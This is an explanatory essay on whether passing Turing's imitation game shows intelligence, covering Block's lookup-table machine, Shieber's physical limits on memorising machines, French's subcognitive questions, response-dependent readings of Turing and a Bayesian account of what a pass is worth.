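Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A definition is supposed to hold in every case we can coherently describe. If someone defined a widow as a woman over thirty whose husband has died, we could refute the definition by describing a widow of nineteen, without having to find one. Behaviourists usually meant their definitions to explain what mental words mean, so a coherently described counterexample could refute those definitions too.

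Someone could instead claim only that, in our world, whatever does well in the imitation game thinks. The lookup-table machine is not a counterexample to this claim, because it could not exist in our world. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, believe that Turing never claimed more than this and that the machine is therefore no objection to him.

The machine may break physical laws about how much information fits into a given space, but Block doubts that this helps anyone who wants to say what intelligence *is*. Suppose "intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies" is offered as a law of human psychology. The machine could still exist in a world with the same human psychology as ours. Or suppose the two always occur together in our world because intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and any creature with this structure can converse. Then, Block says,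 we should identify intelligence with the structure. This seems right, but someone who treats conversation only as a good sign of intelligence can agree with all of it.

Block also suggests that some version of the machine might be physically possible after all. Matter might be infinitely divisible, so that any number of tapes could fit in a space the size of a head. The test might use Basic English, which has only 850 words. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might need only a fairly small number of trees and some tricks like those of ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that program in the 1960s, and it imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords.

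McDermott objects to the tricks for shrinking the table. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A full table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, another for Michio, and one for every other name. A single branch with a storage slot for the name would save space, but the machine would then be keeping track of something it has been told. In McDermott's phrase, "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Anyone who found enough tricks to shrink the table to a practical size would have solved hard problems in artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that the result was unintelligent. Block's argument is therefore most convincing when the machine is the full table, which is impossible to build.

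### Fixed length and exponential search

The programmers have to know how long the test will last, so one might object that its length should be random or unlimited. Block replies that people have a limit too, since few could pass a ninety-year test and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one.

A critic may answer that people stop for irrelevant reasons such as boredom and death. Linguists say that we can understand sentences of any length, even though in practice we cannot follow very long ones. In that idealised sense, perhaps we could converse for ever, whereas the table would still run out of replies. Block agrees that we probably have some unlimited capacity of this kind. But to describe it, the critic must say that a person's language mechanisms would keep working given unlimited memory, suitable motives and no interference from the emotions. A behaviourist cannot use that claim,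 because it is a theory about what is inside the person.

Another objection is that the table grows exponentially. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Daniel Dennett, Block's commentator at a 1978 conference, proposed adding this condition to the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to give sensible replies while avoiding such an explosion.

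Block points out that the new condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, since our own methods may work only because the problems we face are short.

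He adds that other strange machines would satisfy the condition. One contains a record of every particle in your body and calculates how the particles will move, and so what your fingers will type. It could run for ten years as easily as for an hour, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block wrote that such a machine is arguably not intelligent. This is much less convincing than the original example, because the machine reproduces every detail of what happens in your brain. Block told Shieber in 2002 that the claim had gone too far.

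Shieber thinks the condition has a good rationale and is not an arbitrary patch. The lookup-table machine bothers us because it has memorised its answers, and forbidding storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation is a precise way to rule this out. He agrees with Block that the condition constrains the inside of the machine.

### Is Block just redefining the word?

We usually decide whether someone is intelligent from what they say and do. A critic may therefore complain that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a requirement about how the behaviour is produced internally.

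Block replies with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Using a trick from a comic book, Jones plays the first grandmaster's move against the second, then plays the second's answer against the first. Each grandmaster faces brilliant chess, but they are playing each other. Once we know this, we stop treating Jones's moves as evidence of his intelligence, and we don't feel that we have changed the meaning of the word. Our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows good performance to be misleading when it only copies someone else's intelligence.

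The story answers the complaint, but it does not fully explain what is wrong with the lookup-table machine. Jones is a relay, like the two-way radio, but Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with nobody for it to echo. He says the real trouble is that its processing is too elementary and lacks a "richness" that may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more, but he thinks he does not have to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

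That is a fair reply for anyone who finds the machine's lack of intelligence as obvious as a paper clip's lack of life. Most people who hear the argument do, as McDermott acknowledges, but Block can offer little to those who don't.

### Is the machine's behaviour really right?

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man wooing someone with love poetry that a friend whispers to him. He thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, and that as far as psychology is concerned there may be "chaos inside".

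This is partly right. The table's behaviour is faultless only within fixed limits. It has no replies stored for anything typed after the hour ends. If a second judge types exactly what the first one typed, the table gives the same replies, so judges could expose it by comparing transcripts. A behaviourist who considers a long enough stretch of behaviour will therefore find differences between the machine and a person. But Block can always imagine a longer table, one that covers a lifetime and treats all the judges' questions as a single conversation.

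Ben-Yami's comparison suggests a different complaint, that the machine's words are not its own, just as the poetry is not the suitor's. This seems true, but whether words are someone's own depends on where they came from, and two speakers can say the same things in every situation while only one of them is reciting. If the origin of the words counts as part of the behaviour, the disagreement with Block is largely about terminology, since he says that we need a partly causal notion of intelligent behaviour.

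### How long could a real table talk?

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a table could keep going if it had to obey the laws of physics. Suppose that conversation carries β bits of information per second. After t seconds there are about 2<sup>βt</sup> different conversations that the machine might be having. Even if it needs only one bit of storage for each, a store of S bits will run out after

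t = log<sub>2</sub>(S) / β seconds.

For β, he uses a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and a low estimate of 5 bits per word, which gives 16.7 bits per second. For S, he makes the very generous assumption that every Planck-sized piece of space in the universe can store one bit, and he estimates the universe's size from its age. This gives about 2<sup>610</sup> bits, enough for a table covering 610 / 16.7, or about 37, seconds of conversation. Multiplying the universe's radius by ten would add only about 0.6 seconds, because each additional second requires about 100,000 times as much storage. By the same formula, an hour would require about 10<sup>18062</sup> bits.

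The machine could not use all of that space either, because nothing travels faster than light and an answer stored a billion light years away would arrive far too late. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. It also makes the size of the universe irrelevant, so Shieber can drop the one assumption in his earlier calculation that might have been false in a universe with the same physical laws. With storage at a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius would last 5.6 seconds. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds, which he does not count as a Turing Test.

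Shieber's calculation does not rescue the definition, and he doesn't say that it does. In 2007 he had already accepted that Block was right about what is logically possible. The calculation matters to people who treat a passed test as a sign of intelligence. If a witness can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge raises, it cannot be looking up whole conversations, though it could still be unintelligent for some other reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that arguments from physical impossibility exclude the table, but perhaps not every other way of merely simulating intelligence.

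### Could the table be intelligent after all?

McDermott challenges the judgement that nearly everyone else in the debate accepts. He imagines that cognitive science succeeds and someone writes a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. He leaves aside whether the program would have conscious experience, but supposes that it reasons as she does and has her beliefs. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a remark, works out a reply using its knowledge, updates that knowledge and waits for the next remark.

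Compilers, the programs that prepare other programs to run on a computer, often make them faster by doing some of the work in advance. McDermott imagines an extreme case, in which the compiler replaces "read a remark and work out a reply" with a separate instruction for every possible remark. Because each instruction deals with one fixed remark, the compiler can work out the reply beforehand and store it. It then does the same for each later turn until the hour is used up. The result is Block's table, an enormous list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this, then this, then this, type that". Each step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

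McDermott thinks people misjudge the table because they picture a clerk who looks things up without understanding them, and ascribe the clerk's ignorance to the whole system. But if the judge asks Aunt Bertha three arithmetic questions and later asks what they were, the table will give the correct answer, and its answers will never mention looking anything up. McDermott takes this to show that the table's states correspond to Aunt Bertha's memories and not to the clerk's.

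The argument has two weaknesses. First, failing to find the step where intelligence disappears doesn't show that it never does. We can take sand from a heap one grain at a time without finding the grain that makes the difference, and still end up without a heap. The second weakness comes from McDermott's own rule that a team of actors must not produce the table by imagining what Aunt Bertha would say, because the judge would then be talking to the actors after a delay. To work out her replies in advance, the compiler has to carry out the model's calculations for every possible conversation. If those calculations amount to thinking, the finished table looks like a recording of the model's thoughts, much as the actors' table would be a recording of theirs. McDermott insists that the compiling is mindless, but he credits the same calculations with intelligence when the model carries them out.

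One can also grant the machine a little intelligence without McDermott's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this option as not obviously wrong. Blockhead does process information, even if inefficiently, and this together with its excellent behaviour might be enough for some level of intelligence. But intelligence would then require very little of a machine's internal workings. A behaviourist may be happy to accept that, though most people would probably rather give up the definition than say that a tape produced by a cosmic accident can think.

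### How the Chinese room differs

John Searle published a better-known thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers convince people outside that he speaks the language, although he does not understand it. Searle concluded that no program could understand anything merely by manipulating symbols. If he is right, even a computer program that passes an imitation test understands nothing. Block argues only that intelligent behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, which leaves open whether a program that worked in the right way would be intelligent. He rejects Searle's general conclusion and holds that some symbol-manipulating systems do think. Ben-Yami (1993), in *A note on the Chinese room*, objects that a man with only a rulebook could not answer "What is the time?", a question any real speaker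 of Chinese can answer, and that any room able to answer it would have understanding. A text-only lookup table could not answer it either. Block's table for a robot could, because it could include a clock face among the things the robot sees, though each possible reading would make the table larger.

### What follows for trained language models

A language model that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up can't literally be a giant lookup table, though people sometimes dismiss language models as such. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or about 2<sup>44</sup>. By Shieber's formula, a memorising machine with that much storage would run out of stored replies in less than three seconds of conversation, after eight or nine words. The model must therefore work out most of its replies when it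 needs them, by some method far more compact than a list.

In principle, one could write a table of everything a given language model would say in every possible conversation, as one could for any system with a limited number of inputs and a limited time to run. McDermott makes this point about Block's tree. The tree specifies which reply follows which remarks but leaves open how the machine gets from one to the other. He mentions artificial neural networks, the kind of system on which language models are built, as one possibility. We therefore can't tell from the existence of such a table whether the system that produces the replies is intelligent.

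Block's machine also differs from a trained model in who thought of the answers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers can say, "Jones thought of that". But Block expected an intelligent machine to have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he said that its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to produce it. Nobody at an AI company writes a language model's replies in advance, but people did write much of the text it learned from, and it can reproduce a memorised passage word for word. Block's remark that a performance misleads us *to the degree* that it merely echoes another's intelligence allows for such mixed cases. A recited proof is weak evidence of the model's ability in mathematics, while a correct proof of something nobody had proved before is much harder to explain as an echo.

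None of this shows that language models are intelligent. If psychologism is true, whether they are intelligent depends on how they produce their behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot settle the question. In 2020 the philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that the early language model GPT-3 suggested "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". Block's argument allows for such a path but does not show that language models are on it. He described one kind of processing that he thought was clearly too simple, a search through an enormous memory, and he doubted that all unintelligent machines with the right behaviour would share any interesting kind of processing. To show that a trained model is unintelligent, someone would therefore have to find out how it works and argue that working this way is not enough for intelligence.

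## Can the definition of intelligence depend on a judge's opinion?

When Block argued against the lookup-table machine, he let the behaviourist call its replies "sensible" without defining the word. A working definition has to specify which replies are sensible, and there is no obvious end to the things an intelligent speaker might say. Turing's game avoids this problem by bringing in a judge. Block thinks the judge is there because intelligent behaviour is hard to specify but people seem to recognise it when they meet it, so the definer can rely on their verdict.

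French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, uses a parable to illustrate how a test can replace a definition. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying aloft isn't enough either, because clouds do that, and penguins have wings and feathers but don't fly. Eventually the philosophers settle on a test that doesn't require them to say what flight is. One radar screen tracks a seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine, and if the philosophers can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine flies.

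### Block's objections

Under one behavioural definition, a machine is intelligent if and only if judges cannot tell it from a person. Block objects that judges may be too good at telling the two apart. A machine might reason well about everything but have a "machinish" style that a sharp judge would notice. It would then count as unintelligent only because it did not seem human, which would make the definition a form of human chauvinism.

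One way to repair the test is to ask the judge whether each witness is as intelligent as the average human. A machine can then pass even if the judge can tell it is a machine. But this makes the definition circular, because "intelligent" now means "what the judge calls intelligent". Block adds that the repair doesn't remove the chauvinism, since a judge may mistake an unfamiliar way of thinking for stupidity.

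Block gives more weight to the gullibility of judges. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA worked by simple keyword tricks, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost any judge. How easily people are fooled depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and Block thinks it is silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on such things.

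The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the charge of chauvinism misses Turing's claim, since he never said that *only* a machine that passes is intelligent. It adds that his judges, unlike ELIZA's users, know that one witness is a machine and are trying to identify it, and that a machine would have to succeed in many such games. These conditions make a mistaken pass less likely, but they don't help a definition much, because a definition has to give the right answer even when the judges are poor. The circularity doesn't affect Turing's own game either, because the judge decides who is human, not who is intelligent. Gullibility is therefore the main problem for anyone who wants to make a judge's verdict sufficient for intelligence.

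### Putting the judge into the concept

The gullibility objection assumes that there is already a fact about whether the machine is intelligent, which the judge may get wrong. Some properties do not seem to be independent of observers in this way. Many philosophers think that to be red is to look red to normal viewers in normal conditions. Individual viewers can still make mistakes. A white shirt looks red under a red stage light but is still white, and a tomato is red even if a colour-blind man can't tell it from a green one. But if something looked red to every normal viewer in good daylight, it would be odd to suggest that it might really be green.

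Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, gives the general form:

- Something has property F if and only if observers of kind O, in conditions C, judge that it has F.

For red, O stands for people with normal colour vision and C for good daylight. "Judge" covers many kinds of response, including sensations. The statement is meant to be true a priori, that is, knowable without investigating the world. It must also be informative. If we define normal viewers as those who see red things as red, the formula is true but uninformative. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls formulas like this "whatever-it-takes" formulations.

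Proudfoot believes that Turing thought of intelligence as depending on a judge's opinion. Her main evidence is the last section of his 1948 report, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". She quotes Turing as saying that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. One man might therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not. Turing then describes his chess experiment, the first imitation game, as an experiment "on these lines".

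On Proudfoot's reading, Turing's criterion is that a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge in the imitation game, played in the actual world with no topic barred. The restriction to the actual world excludes the lookup-table machine. An average judge is not an expert on machines, as Turing stipulated in 1952. Wheeler explains that a machine "appears intelligent", in a measurable sense, if it fools the judge at least as often as the man does in the man-woman game. Proudfoot writes "if", not "if and only if", so a machine that loses may still be intelligent.

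The philosopher Shlomo Danziger reads Turing differently, although he too thinks that intelligence depends on people's attitudes. He doubts that a machine could become intelligent through the verdict of one judge who, for a few minutes, doesn't know which witness is the machine. In his view, it depends on how society regards machines when everyone knows what they are. According to Danziger, most people in 1950 considered "thinking machine" a contradiction in terms, so no machine could count as intelligent however well it performed. The game tested only whether engineers could make a machine *behave* intelligently. Turing expected the use of words to change by the end of the century, and Danziger takes him to mean that success in the game would help cause this change. If society came to see some machines as intelligent, they would then be intelligent.

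Proudfoot replies that Turing called his game a "criterion for 'thinking'" and never mentioned a need for society's approval. Turing had also ruled out settling the question by opinion poll. On the radio in 1952, he imagined a listener who admits that a machine could do everything Turing has described but won't call it thinking. If Turing expected this response to each success, he had little reason to rely on the game to change people's minds.

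### Was Turing a behaviourist?

If Turing was a behaviourist, the judge in his game is only an instrument for measuring behaviour. Max Newman seems to have understood him that way. In the 1952 discussion, Newman said that under Turing's test "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticize the method", and Turing did not object. Many later readers agree, including French, who sums up Turing's claim as "Whatever acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent."

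The design of the game is evidence against reading Turing as a behaviourist. A behaviourist could set the machine a series of tasks and mark the results, without a second witness, deception or a judge who has to guess. Proudfoot thinks these features make sense only if the judge's reaction is part of what intelligence is. She also rejects Moor's view that passing is evidence of intelligence, arguing that if intelligence depends partly on us, there is no observer-independent fact for the evidence to support. Turing's one attempt at a definition of thinking doesn't sound like a behaviourist's either. He said on the radio that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", though he offered this only to show that he didn't want to give a definition.

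The 1948 passage supports Proudfoot less than it may seem to, because it describes when we *regard* something as intelligent. A doctor could say that whether people regard a mole as harmless depends on their training, without believing that their training makes it harmless. Wheeler, who agrees that Turing held some response-dependent view, moves from how we regard something to what it is by reading "regard" as "rightly regard". Gonçalves and Peter Millican instead take Turing to be warning against prejudice. In the same report, Turing does dismiss some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", but he adds that we cannot wholly ignore them because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional, which is difficult to read as only a complaint about bias.

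A weaker interpretation may fit the word "criterion" better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this interpretation from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria". On this view, behaviour can establish that something thinks, but only together with other facts about it or its world, such as that nobody could build the lookup-table machine. A behaviourist holds that behaviour is enough by itself. Turing's texts don't make clear which view he held, and he may not have had a worked-out theory.

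### Which judges?

Whether or not Turing held it, the response-dependent view suits intelligence less well than colour, because people's experience of machines changes over the decades far more than normal colour vision does. Suppose that men fool the judge in 40% of man-woman games and a new chatbot fools average judges in 45% of its games. By Proudfoot's criterion, the chatbot is intelligent. Newspapers then report the evasions it uses most, and a year later the unchanged program fools judges in only 15% of games, so by the same criterion it is no longer intelligent.

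If the criterion is only a sufficient condition, the most gullible generation of average judges decides which machines are intelligent, because a machine that fools them qualifies permanently. A defender can use this reading to dismiss the later result and say that the chatbot was intelligent in the first year and presumably still is.

Alternatively, we could fix the judges of one period as the standard. We might treat colour the same way. If a disease made everyone colour-blind tomorrow, tomatoes would still be red, because "red" means what looks red to people with our present eyesight. Likewise, "intelligent" could mean whatever would convince the average judge of 1950. The chatbot's status would be stable, but the choice of year would be arbitrary, and judges from 1950 and 2000 might disagree about the same machine. Hardly anyone in 1950 had exchanged typed messages with a computer, so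 their verdicts might reflect their inexperience more than the machine's abilities.

Idealising the judges avoids this. Judges with unlimited time, a full knowledge of programmers' tricks and no prejudice against machines would not fall for ELIZA. But we would have to say what they are ideal at. Judges who are perfect at telling machines from people would use any difference, including ones unrelated to intelligence. If they are perfect at recognising intelligence, the definition becomes Wright's empty formula again. To avoid that, we would have to say which differences matter, which the judge was meant to make unnecessary.

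Turing's own views make it even harder to describe an ideal judge. He thought that people who can see how a machine works stop regarding it as thinking and see only "a sort of unimaginative donkey work", so he wanted judges who knew little about machines. Wheeler finds this uncomfortable because, if an AI expert wrongly denies that a machine is intelligent, the only explanation for her error under Proudfoot's criterion is that she is not an average judge. That comes close to saying that she is wrong because she disagrees with novices.

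Danziger's view allows us to accept the change. Money works the same way, since a banknote stops being money when people no longer accept it, even though the paper has not changed. The consequences are harder to accept for intelligence. Danziger recognises that if half of society came to see certain machines as intelligent and the other half did not, there would be no objective way to settle the dispute. On this view, a whole society could not be mistaken either. If everyone in a society believed that deaf people could not think, the belief would be true there until attitudes changed. But surely those people could think all along, and the society was wrong about them.

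Idealised judges seem the best of these options, because they allow for whole societies being wrong. But describing them requires an account of intelligence that does not rely on judges. Wheeler proposes that judges' reactions only pick out what we are talking about. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, and later found that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Its chemistry now determines what counts as water, so H<sub>2</sub>O that didn't seem watery would still be water, and fool's gold is not gold however convincing it looks. In the same way, judges' reactions would provisionally pick out the intelligent things, and some underlying computational organisation would determine which of them really were intelligent.

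Wheeler thinks this also avoids a circularity in Proudfoot's version. We can explain redness by sensations of red without mentioning redness again, but judging is an exercise of intelligence, so explaining intelligence by a judge's verdicts risks being circular. His own proposal handles the chatbot easily, because newspaper articles don't change the chatbot's organisation. It also gives up the idea that a judge's opinion defines intelligence, and it assumes that intelligent things share an organisation that science can discover. Block's Martians, who are intelligent but think by very different mechanisms, give us reason to doubt this assumption unless we describe the organisation very broadly.

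### Questions that only a human life could answer

French accepts that anything able to pass Turing's test would be intelligent. He objects that a thorough judge would expose any machine that had not experienced the world as people do, however intelligent it was. He compares Turing's test to a "seagull test" for flight, which only something indistinguishable from a seagull could pass. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail it, even though they fly.

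The judge would do this with what French calls subcognitive questions, which reveal unconscious associations between ideas. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". A judge could measure this effect in a group of people the day before, repeat the task with both witnesses, and choose as the human the one whose times were closer to the group's average. If someone objects that reaction times are irrelevant to intelligence, the judge can instead ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear, dry leaves as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French expected most people from the same culture to give similar ratings, and he thought that no programmer could write down all the associations behind them.

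French also denied that the rules could ban such questions, because a fair test of intelligence has to cover skills such as making analogies and sorting things into categories, and people use the same associations for those. The shape of the body also affects these associations. French imagined someone exactly like us except that his eyes are on his knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would be very different for him, so his associations would differ from ours and a judge could detect this, even though nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence.

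The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several doubts. The organisers could hide reaction times, just as the teleprinter hides voices. Few judges would think of such questions unprompted. People may also agree less than French supposed. For example, at least one contributor to the entry thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word from his college days. A machine that learns might also acquire the associations through training, as children do.

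Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to show that a program could answer such questions from text alone. His program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often words appeared near each other. To rate "Flugly" as a name, he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". Of the 508,833 pages containing "teddy" and "bear", 421 had such a word close to "bear". The figures were 4 out of 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. On a scale from 1 to 10, these became ratings of 10, 2 and 1, the same order as French's own ratings. However, the actress's rating rests on a single page, and Turney chose the search terms himself, although he allowed himself only one attempt per question. French replied that the method failed on other simple questions of the same kind.

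Language models learn from far more text, but their associations still differ from ours. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models associate with abstract concepts. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed with people much less than people agree with one another. Three leading models examined more closely gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer about emotions and inner states. According to *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), models match human ratings of words on many features but do much worse on those connected with the senses and movement. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) found patterns in human imagination that recur across populations but not in language models, although the models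 did well at judging sensory similarity. These findings support French's claim that living a human life leaves detectable traces. They don't show that a judge would find those traces in a short conversation, since the differences emerge from comparing many answers.

Even if French is right about the traces, his argument shows only that a machine could fail the imitation game and still be intelligent, which Turing had already accepted. It gives no reason to doubt a machine that passes. French could answer that a sufficient condition is of little use if only humans can meet it. How hard it is for a machine to meet it depends on what the judges ask. A mindless program may fool judges who ask a few casual questions. Judges who ask a hundred rating questions and compare the answers with a survey of people's answers will rarely be fooled, but they may reject an intelligent machine because it lacks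 a human experience such as riding a bicycle.

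## How strong is the evidence from a passed test?

Passing a test can be evidence of intelligence even if the test doesn't define it. A hypothetical lookup-table machine does little to weaken that evidence, because such a machine could never exist. James Moor defended the Turing test on these grounds in 1976 and again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arranges the claims that people might make for the test from strongest to weakest:

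- Passing is logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence.
- Passing is logically sufficient, so nothing unintelligent could possibly pass.
- Passing is a criterion, which establishes intelligence when combined with other facts about the machine or the world.
- Passing gives probabilistic support, which makes intelligence more likely by some amount.

Block's machine counts against any claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence, and French's argument counts against any claim that intelligence requires passing. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti hold an unusual position that is not on this list. They argue that failing rules out intelligence but passing does not establish it. An intelligent machine that refused to lie would be a counterexample to the first part, because a judge could expose it by asking, "Are you a machine?" The claim that a pass gives probabilistic support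 for intelligence is the hardest of these claims to refute, but it is not very informative until someone specifies how much support.

### Moor's inductive test

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, quotes Moor as saying that he believes another person thinks because this belief is part of a theory that explains the person's behaviour. The theory assumes that certain processes go on inside the person. Moor saw no reason why we could not come to know this about a computer in the same way.

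*Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (Saygin et al., 2000) describes two reasons James Moor gave for using an imitation game to collect evidence of thinking. First, the judge can test, directly or indirectly, almost every activity that we would count as a sign of thinking. Second, the test is severe, because a machine can't pass by being good at only one thing, however complex.

Keith Gunderson questioned the test's breadth in 1964. He imagined a salesman who advertises a vacuum cleaner as "all-purpose" and shows a customer that it picks up dust. When the customer asks what else it can do, the salesman says that picking up dust is what vacuum cleaners are for. Gunderson thought Turing had made the same mistake, because playing the imitation game is only one of the many things thinkers do. John Stevenson replied that a machine must be able to do a great deal to play the game well. This seems right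 if the judge makes full use of the freedom to ask about anything, but Gunderson's comparison is fair if the judge asks only about the weather and the witness's weekend.

Moor accepted that other evidence could change our minds about a machine that had passed. We might see it fail at a task outside the test, or find out how it works. In 2001 he gave the example of discovering that a human was operating the machine by remote control. But he denied that we need such evidence before drawing any conclusion. A doctor can reasonably diagnose measles from a rash and a fever, and then withdraw the diagnosis after a blood test. Similarly, someone who had talked to Block's machine for an hour could reasonably think it intelligent until they saw the tape.

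In 1978 Douglas Stalker objected that Moor was really offering an explanation of the machine's success and had not shown that it was the best one. Stalker preferred an explanation that mentioned only the machine's physical structure, program and surroundings. Moor answered that the two explanations need not compete. We can explain a computer's behaviour by changes in its circuits, by the instructions in its program or by what it is thinking, much as we can say that a driver stopped because the light was red without denying that nerve signals moved her foot. He thought the explanation in terms of thinking would probably be the easiest to understand.

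Moor's answer shows that a mechanical explanation doesn't rule out thinking, but not that thinking is present. We can also explain a thermostat by its circuits or by its "wanting" the room to be warm, and most people take only the first explanation seriously. Shieber adds that the best available explanation may still be wrong. He also doubts that anyone can rank "the machine is intelligent" against "the machine is looking up its replies" without assuming the answer. His calculations about memorising machines rule out the lookup explanation, but not other alternatives to intelligence.

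Proudfoot rejects Moor's view as a reading of Turing, but his proposal could still be the best use for the test.

### How much a pass should change our minds

We can make the idea of support exact with the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a result occurs when a hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. For an imitation test, it is

the pass rate of intelligent systems ÷ the pass rate of unintelligent systems.

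We multiply the odds we gave before the test by this ratio, following Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that we think a new system has a 10% chance of being intelligent, and that 90% of intelligent systems pass our test, as do 30% of unintelligent ones. An intelligent system is then three times as likely to pass as an unintelligent one, so a pass triples the odds that the system is intelligent, from 1:9 to 3:9. That is a probability of 25%, so the system is still probably unintelligent, even though it passed a test that nine out of ten intelligent systems pass.

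In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are intelligent. Ninety of these pass the test, as do 270 of the 900 unintelligent ones, so only 90 of the 360 passes come from intelligent systems. The table shows how that share changes when only the pass rate of the unintelligent systems varies.

| Pass rate of unintelligent systems | Intelligent systems that pass | Unintelligent systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is intelligent |
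|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | about 91% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 80% | 90 | 720 | about 11% |

The 80% row might apply if companies have learnt what convinces judges and build their systems to do it. A pass then raises the probability that a system is intelligent only from 10% to about 11%, even though intelligent systems still pass just as often.

French complains that the test is too hard for intelligent machines. If it fails them for irrelevant reasons, a pass is also weaker evidence of intelligence. Suppose half of the intelligent systems that would otherwise have passed refuse to pretend to be human. Their pass rate falls from 90% to 45%, while unintelligent systems still pass 30% of the time. The ratio therefore falls from 3 to 1.5, and a pass raises the probability of intelligence to only about 14%.

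The starting probability matters too. With the original ratio of 3, a passed test should raise a probability of 50% to 75%, and a probability of 1% to about 3%. Someone who is certain that no machine can think starts at zero and stays there whatever happens, because multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero. Shieber makes this point about philosophers such as Searle, who believe they have already settled the question by argument.

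The main difficulty is finding figures for the formula. Doctors can measure how often a screening test is wrong by trying it on patients whose condition they have established by other means, such as a biopsy. Nobody has a collection of machines already known to be intelligent or unintelligent, so we have to estimate the second pass rate by thinking about how an unintelligent machine might pass. People who disagree about what intelligence is will disagree about that too.

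Turing never explained how a given level of success in his test should change our confidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the test "greatly underspecified" for this reason. It suggests that the change depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the judge and of the human witness, and the number of separate games. Judges could also provide more information by stating how likely they think it is that a witness is human, since a judge who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure cast the same vote.

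### Lucky passes and interactive proof

A machine typing at random could in principle produce an hour of sensible conversation, though this is absurdly improbable. Selmer Bringsjord argued in 1994 that a less extreme kind of luck is a serious problem, because even in a fairly long game with expert players, an unintelligent machine might happen to get questions it can handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this as an objection to a test consisting of a single game, which is how it interprets Moor's view of the test. It replies that enough long games against different skilled people can make the chance of a lucky success as small as we like.

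Shieber developed this reply using interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. In his example, Peter claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that we could not turn one into the other just by moving the dots around. Victoria can't check this herself, so she proceeds as follows:

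1. She secretly chooses one of the networks at random.
2. She scrambles the positions of its dots and shows Peter the result.
3. Peter says which network it came from.

If the networks are different, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, the scrambled copy matches both equally well, and he can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each round. His chance of being right k times in a row is then 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds. Victoria can never be certain that the networks differ, but she knows how unlikely Peter would be to pass by guessing.

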